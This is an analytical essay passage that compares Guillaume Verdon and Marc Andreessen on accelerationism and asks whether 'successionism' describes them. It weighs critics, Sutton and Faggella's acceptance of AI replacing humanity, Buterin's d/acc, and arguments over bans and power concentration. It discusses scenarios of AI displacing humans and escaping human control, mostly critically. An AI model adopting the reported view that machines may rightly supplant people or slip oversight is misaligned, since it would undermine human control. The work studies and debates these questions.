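Andreessen wants the human population to grow much larger, and he counts depopulation among his enemies. He wrote that the planet could "quite easily" hold 50 billion people, about six times as many as today, with far more on other planets later. He took from the economist Julian Simon the idea that people are "the ultimate resource", because more people have more ideas, which create the abundance that supports more people.

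Like Verdon, Andreessen wants humanity to use far more energy, but he wants it because it lets more people live better. He would raise everyone to the American level of energy consumption and then multiply that by 1,000. Americans use roughly 10 kilowatts each, so 50 billion people at his target would use about 5 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 1.17 on the Kardashev scale that Verdon uses. That is about three times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the waste heat would make the planet unlivable unless most of the energy was used off Earth.

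Andreessen doesn't oppose changing people. One heading in his manifesto is "Becoming Technological Supermen", although the text under it is mostly about education, practical skills and ambition. He also wrote that people form "symbiotic relationships with machines", and Fortune (2023) noted that he had used similar language before. Verdon also uses the word "symbiotic" in 2026, but he includes machines with interests of their own. Andreessen's examples are companies and networks in which machines make people more capable.

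Andreessen's firm has published several conversations that suggest he hasn't changed his position. On January 1, 2026, it reran Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 discussion of the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. According to the firm's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he sees AI less as a replacement for people than as "a universal layer of cognitive augmentation". A month later, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he argued that AI will expand human capability rather than replace it.

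His picture of augmented life isn't always attractive. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted him describing programmers who have stopped sleeping and are "absolutely ecstatic" because they write five to 20 times as much code. Critics took this as indifference to workers, but humans are still at the center of the scene he describes.

| | Verdon | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| What he values | Growth, persistence and total intelligence | Abundance, achievement and more people |
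| Place of humans | One form of intelligence among many | Masters and beneficiaries |
| Role of AI | Partner, extension of people, and perhaps an independent form of life | Tool that solves problems and augments people |
| Ground of the argument | Thermodynamics and evolution | Economics, history and human ambition |
| Policy | No AI regulation for now, open source, a right to own computing power | Free markets, few limits on AI, much more nuclear power |

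They are close on policy. Andreessen wrote that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI are "a form of murder", and in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) he again blamed regulation and other institutional barriers for holding back progress. *Beyond P(doom)*, published by CSIS, introduces him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which gives his view an official audience.

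Verdon and Andreessen would disagree if human involvement slowed growth. Suppose companies run entirely by AI grew twice as fast as companies where people approve the major decisions. Verdon's principle that we converge on maximal growth favors removing people from those decisions, though he might object if doing so concentrated power. Andreessen could not accept their removal as the general rule for the economy and still call humans the masters of technology.

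### Why would humans stay in charge?

Andreessen mostly asserts that humans will stay in control of technology. He wrote in his manifesto that we "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", and the surrounding sentences are about refusing to be victims. The passage might encourage people to stay in control, but it gives no reason to expect that they will succeed. Elsewhere in the manifesto, he makes economic arguments that could support his claim.

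One is comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's idea that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others. Andreessen concludes that free markets guarantee high employment "regardless of the level of technology". But if a machine costs $1 an hour to run and does in that hour what takes a person 50 hours, no employer would pay the person more than 2 cents an hour for the job. If machine time stayed scarce, it would cost more and wages would fall less, but Andreessen hopes to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". He could reply that tiny wages would buy a lot because goods would be nearly free too, which might be true of pencils but is less likely for land.

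He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. This is good evidence that people have benefited from past technology, but it doesn't show who will make the decisions, since people can live comfortably under rulers they didn't choose. Andreessen grants that it is "undoubtedly true" that machines take choices away from us by making decisions for us, but he thinks the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for it. Even if this is a good trade, it doesn't make people the masters of their machines.

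Andreessen's view of AI as a tool might fill the gap. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he argued that AI is "best understood as code". But computer viruses are code too, and the people who write them often can't stop them once they spread.

Simon's argument for more people has a similar weakness. If people are the ultimate resource because they produce ideas, they lose that status once machines produce better ideas for less. Andreessen would then have to value people for their own sake. He probably does, since he writes that he believes in humanity and in human flourishing, but Simon's economic argument would no longer support his position.

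If human control takes work to maintain, "risk management" and "trust and safety" are obvious places to start. Andreessen lists both as names for a campaign "against technology and against life", and he offers no other safeguard against losing control of AI. Verdon never promises that humans will stay in charge, but he has suggested several safeguards. They include open models, personal ownership and, as he told Fridman, liability for whoever deploys an AI.

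## Is it fair to call effective accelerationism successionist?

The word fits Verdon fairly well and Andreessen badly. Arguments about it get confused because people use "successionism" for at least four claims, which are easier to keep apart if each has a name:

- Prediction: machines will replace humans as the leading form of intelligence.
- Preference: they should.
- Acceptance: it would be acceptable if they did.
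- Non-resistance: nobody should try to prevent it.

Anyone who prefers succession presumably also accepts it, but otherwise the claims are fairly independent. Many AI safety researchers predict succession, at least if the industry carries on as it is, and are horrified by it. A libertarian might hate the idea of succession and still think that a government strong enough to prevent it would be worse. Someone could also accept succession a million years from now, by beings our descendants had chosen, and fight to stop it happening in the next ten years.

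### The charges

Ellen Huet of Bloomberg News called some of the movement's ideas "deeply unsettling", pointing to Verdon's "post-humanism" and the idea that AI might displace humans through natural selection. Her point about post-humanism is well supported, since the *Notes* apply the word to Beff himself. The idea about natural selection is weaker evidence of successionism because it is only a prediction, and Dan Hendrycks makes much the same prediction as a warning.

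In Truthdig in December 2023, the philosopher Émile Torres treated e/acc as an extension of "TESCREAL", an acronym Torres and Timnit Gebru coined for a group of Silicon Valley beliefs that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. On this account, e/accs and effective altruists differ mainly over how dangerous AI is. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether such a label is informative. It isn't very informative about succession, since it covers both Verdon and people who want to halt AI to save humanity. But Torres has a point about the movements' shared ancestry. If only pleasure and suffering count, as hedonic utilitarians think, then replacing humans with much happier machines would be an improvement. Verdon didn't invent indifference to substrate, and some of his opponents would have trouble explaining why they reject his version of it.

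Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the most serious accusation, also in December 2023. He wrote that Jezos supports actions that Jezos himself thinks would probably kill everyone, and is fine with this. Mowshowitz distinguished Jezos from his followers, estimating that perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their profiles shared the position. He also gave Jezos credit for believing in something and openly standing by it. One of Mowshowitz's readers defended Jezos on another point, calling it simply false that he doesn't care about consciousness. That seems right, given how much the *Notes* say about spreading it.

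The accusation conflates what Verdon expects with what he would mind. He forecast coexistence to Fridman that same month, so he doesn't seem to expect everyone to die. Mowshowitz reported, and shared, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's impression that Yudkowsky and Verdon disagree only about whether the outcome would be good. But they also disagree about what the outcome would be, because Verdon thinks markets will select for AIs that help people. Mowshowitz is more convincing about values, because nothing in Verdon's theory makes the disappearance of humans a loss in itself, provided that something at least as intelligent carries on.

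Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accuses the movement of "subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative framed as inevitable". Most of its evidence comes from Andreessen's manifesto, which it calls fascism in digital clothing, and it warns of a feudal world where "tech oligarchs determine humanity's course". If Techdirt is right, Andreessen wants a few people to rule the rest, which would be bad but isn't succession, because the oligarchs are human. The complaint about inevitability applies better to Verdon.

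Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) says that e/acc has amplified successionism and that Verdon wants advanced AI as fast as possible "even at the expense of humanity". In support, it quotes his line about having no particular allegiance to biology. That line shows neutrality between humans and machines, but a neutral person could still oppose sacrificing either. Vox also says that "tech heavyweights have come on board", citing Andreessen's list of patron saints, Garry Tan's profile and investment, and a post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". This is weak evidence that any of them wants humanity replaced, and Altman's post reads like a joke.

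Jan Kulveit's 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain why successionist ideas spread. He suggests that people who build AI feel a tension between knowing the arguments that it might end badly and wanting to be the heroes of their own lives. A story in which replacement is noble or inevitable relieves that tension. Kulveit lists the thermodynamic passage from the *Notes* among the ideas that such a story can draw on. He also lists Andreessen's "masters of technology" line, an odd choice because a successionist would have to disagree with it.

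This may well be good psychology, but Kulveit says he is setting aside whether the ideas are true. Verdon explains his opponents in the same way, telling Hsu that doomers can't live with uncertainty and would lose their friends if they changed their minds. Even if both explanations are correct, we would still have to examine each side's arguments.

### Sutton and Faggella

Other people endorse succession much more plainly. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), says that "succession to AI is inevitable". According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he adds that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we shouldn't resist. It is hard to say both so calmly without also accepting succession. Sutton compares AIs to children, whom we guide but don't control, though most parents don't expect their children to displace them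 from existence.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, puts more weight on preference. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Vox reports his argument that consciousness is like a flame, and that humanity is the torch carrying it now but something else might carry it further. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be okay if no humans survived, because AIs trained on human writing would preserve something of the human spirit. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Vox concludes that the view isn't fringe. Attendance doesn't establish agreement, though, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

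In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore repeats the author David A. Price's term for people with such views, "cheerful apocalyptics". Despite the word "Secretly" in the title, Sutton and Faggella are open about their views.

Verdon is milder than either man, because he wants humans to be part of the posthuman future and spends a lot of time on how they could be. But in one respect he is less careful than Faggella, who at least asks what would make a successor worthy. The *Notes* leave that to evolution, which is supposed to weed out unconscious machines without anyone checking whether they are conscious.

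### Verdon's replies

One of Verdon's replies is that human lineages change anyway. Even Vox grants that we can't expect people to look the same in a million years. But this supports only the prediction, and only a loose version of it. Kulveit says successionist arguments often take a motte-and-bailey form, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and then goes back to a bolder one. The modest claim is that "some form of succession in future may happen and even be desirable", and the bolder one is that the kind we will get by default is good. Genetic drift supports the modest claim, but drift over the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed is very weak evidence about whether we should hand over to machines this century. Kulveit thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and collectively, and then decide, which would be compatible with everything Verdon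 says about evolution.

Another reply is that fear of AI helps bring about what people fear. Verdon told Hsu that people obsessed with terrible viruses start exploring dangerous designs, and then one leaks from a lab. He also thinks stories about all-powerful AI persuaded the heads of AI companies that such AI would be an enormously valuable product, and so helped start the race the storytellers feared.

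Both of these can happen, but a danger doesn't always shrink when people stop thinking about it, and Verdon doesn't believe it does. When he described a stagnant future civilization to Hsu, he said that its people might convince themselves asteroids weren't a problem, and then one would wipe them out. Companies and perhaps AIs respond to our beliefs, unlike asteroids. So the reply is a good objection to research that creates the hazard or threats that provoke a conflict, but not to testing models or working out how to keep control of them.

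His main practical reply is that spreading AI widely protects people better than central control. He thinks the greatest danger is a huge gap in capability, because whoever is far ahead can predict and dominate everyone else. Concentrated power also attracts the people most eager to abuse it. Even if a good person runs an AI company, someone worse could take over.

Vitalik Buterin pointed out a weakness in this in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If improvement is faster than exponential, a small lead grows. Suppose two AIs have capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0, and each one's yearly growth rate equals its current capability, so they start out growing at 110% and 100% a year, compounded continuously. After half a year they are at about 2.4 and 2.0, and the lead has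 gone from 10% to 22%. After nine-tenths of a year they are at 110 and 10. This formula reaches infinity within the year, so real growth can't follow it for long, but AI that speeds up AI research could behave like this for a while. Open-source releases would help only if they came quickly enough to keep shrinking the lead.

Even a perfect balance among AIs might not protect humans. The European powers of the 1880s were fairly well balanced against each other, and they still divided up Africans' land. Verdon would answer that everyone should own a personal AI, so that ordinary people count among the powers. That depends on the owners staying in control of their AIs, which is the point in dispute. Spreading AI is a good defense against tyranny, but I think it's a much weaker one against succession.

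Lastly, Verdon and Hsu argued that a ban would need a world government. If every country stopped except Singapore, Singapore would win. So somebody would have to police everyone on Earth with a computer, including, as Verdon said, "every person in a basement", and whoever did the policing could rule everyone else. Hsu compared this to the Butlerian Jihad in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, a war after which building a thinking machine carries the death penalty. Verdon added that if America and China agreed to pause, they would secretly carry on, because AI is useful in a way that nuclear weapons aren't.

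This is the strongest of his replies. A permanent, airtight ban would probably require frightening powers, and there would be an incentive to cheat. But governments could do a lot short of that. The most capable models currently need large clusters of specialized chips, which are easier to find than a small hidden operation. A treaty between the few countries that have these clusters might gain ten years without a world government, even if there were some violations.

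Verdon's own work may make a ban harder to enforce. He guessed that Anthropic's Mythos takes around a megawatt to run, and he hopes for chips that deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. The same model would then run on 100 watts, about as much as an old light bulb, and no inspector would find it. If bans become impossible to enforce, that will be partly because people like Verdon built such efficient hardware. Even a decisive case against a ban would not justify accepting succession, which might still be a tragedy that nobody can prevent without doing too much harm.

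### Could we keep the variety and cut the risk?

Hsu offered Verdon a good counterargument on the doomers' behalf. He suggested that they could accept as much variety as possible, provided that the risk of things going very badly for humans stays as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade". He said that disruptive inventions come from the extremes of the distribution, so anyone who cuts the extremes locks in the current system, and a rigid system fails when the world changes around it.

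But people routinely limit the worst outcomes while keeping the chance of good ones. Drug companies test new compounds on a few volunteers before selling them to millions. San Francisco's startups, which Verdon gave as an example of useful variety, can make wild bets because a startup's failure doesn't destroy the city.

Verdon also compared accelerationists to investors, who take calculated risks and get rich while timid people keep their money safe. An investment might gain 50% in a normal year but have a 5% chance each year of losing everything. After 20 years, the average result would be about 1,200 times the original stake, but 64% of the investors would have nothing. Somebody who cares about averages might take that bet, but Verdon says he wants civilization to persist, which gives him more reason than most people to turn it down.

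The strongest point in favor of Verdon's answer is that nobody knows in advance which experiments will lead to wonderful things and which to catastrophe. A rule strict enough to prevent a catastrophe would also block some wonderful things, most likely where the same system could produce either. That loss is real and might be very large, but Verdon said the trade was impossible, and he gave little argument for that.

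### Can anyone steer?

Much of this depends on whether people can influence where technology goes. Verdon told Hsu that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress", which seems to conflict with his talk of a steerable world.

The two remarks can be reconciled if people can affect how soon and how widely each kind of posthuman life appears, but can't prevent any kind from appearing somewhere. Competition gives this view some support, since anyone who slows down alone gets left behind. But that is a coordination problem rather than a law of nature, and groups of people sometimes solve coordination problems.

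Verdon's behavior also suggests that he thinks much of the future is undecided. He campaigns against regulation and fears a world government that would stifle progress, which he would have little reason to fear if nothing could stifle progress. He told Hsu's colleague that he wants to steer technology "towards maybe being less anthropocentric". Someone trying to move the world in that direction can't also say that he merely accepts where it was already going. If people can steer the future, accepting succession is a choice, and Verdon should give a reason for it.

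Buterin thinks acceleration can be steered. He and Verdon debated for over an hour and a half on March 25, 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) gives the central question as whether acceleration can be steered or is beyond our control. It sums up e/acc as the view that progress is "the only path forward", and d/acc as the view that we should accelerate carefully "or risk losing control". The two men also discussed whether slowing AI down is realistic and how humans can stay relevant as AI systems grow more powerful.

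Buterin had developed his position over several years. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with Andreessen that technology could make the future vastly better, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He drew the accelerationist view as danger behind us and utopia ahead. His own picture also puts danger behind us, but shows several paths forward, some of them bad. He argued that choosing between them takes "active human intention", because maximizing profit won't automatically lead to the good ones.

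The "d" in d/acc stands for several words, including defensive, decentralized and democratic. Looking back after a year, Buterin (2025) described d/acc as speeding up technology that helps people defend themselves more than it helps them do harm, and that spreads power instead of concentrating it. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and prediction markets. He worries that superintelligent AI could irreversibly disempower humans if it is built the wrong way.

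This approach needs much less control over the world than a ban does. Spending more on air filters and vaccines this decade will make us safer from engineered viruses, even if nobody can stop biotechnology in general. The approach is less convincing against AI itself, because many technologies help with both attack and defense, and a system far smarter than its defenders might find a way around whatever they built.

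Buterin and Verdon overlap quite a lot on how people can stay relevant. Both like open source and distrust central power. Verdon thinks people should keep up by owning AIs that extend their minds and, if necessary, by changing their bodies. Buterin is also interested in connecting brains to computers. But *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) also discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom or agency. That would leave some room for people who don't keep up, whereas Verdon warns them to "accelerate or die".

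### The test applied to Verdon

Verdon believes most of the prediction, since he expects people who stay as they are to die out. He has been less sure that machines alone will prevail, and he told Fridman that this was "not clear".

He would like humans and machines to flourish together, but that preference is conditional because his measure of progress gives no extra weight to humans. If machines without us produced more intelligence and lasted longer, that would be the better outcome under his theory, whatever he felt about it.

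The successionist label fits Guillaume Verdon most clearly in the sense of accepting that humans may be succeeded. He has defended a substrate-neutral morality since 2022, first as Beff Jezos and later under his own name, and he says he is at peace with every path. He objects to needless suffering along the way and to a single AI ruling everyone, but neither objection rules out a peaceful future in which many competing machines run things and humans gradually fade away.

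Verdon also comes close to non-resistance. He resists tyranny by AI, and some of his remedies might help people keep control for a while, but he opposes efforts to preserve human primacy for its own sake. So it is fair to call him a successionist in the sense that he accepts succession, but unfair to say that he wants people dead or is as keen on being replaced as Faggella's guests are.

### The test applied to Andreessen

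Andreessen rejects the prediction, saying that humans will always be the masters of technology. He wants 50 billion people with machines working for them. He hasn't said that he would accept a world run by machines, and his praise for people who might accept one is poor evidence that he would. Vox and Kulveit both group him with successionists based on associations and a line that suggests the opposite.

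Non-resistance is more awkward for him. He doesn't ask anyone to stand aside for a successor, because he doesn't expect one, but he opposes much of what people would do to prevent succession, including most regulation of AI and "risk management" in general. It would be wrong to accuse him of favoring succession, but people who would share the risk might still reject his approach.
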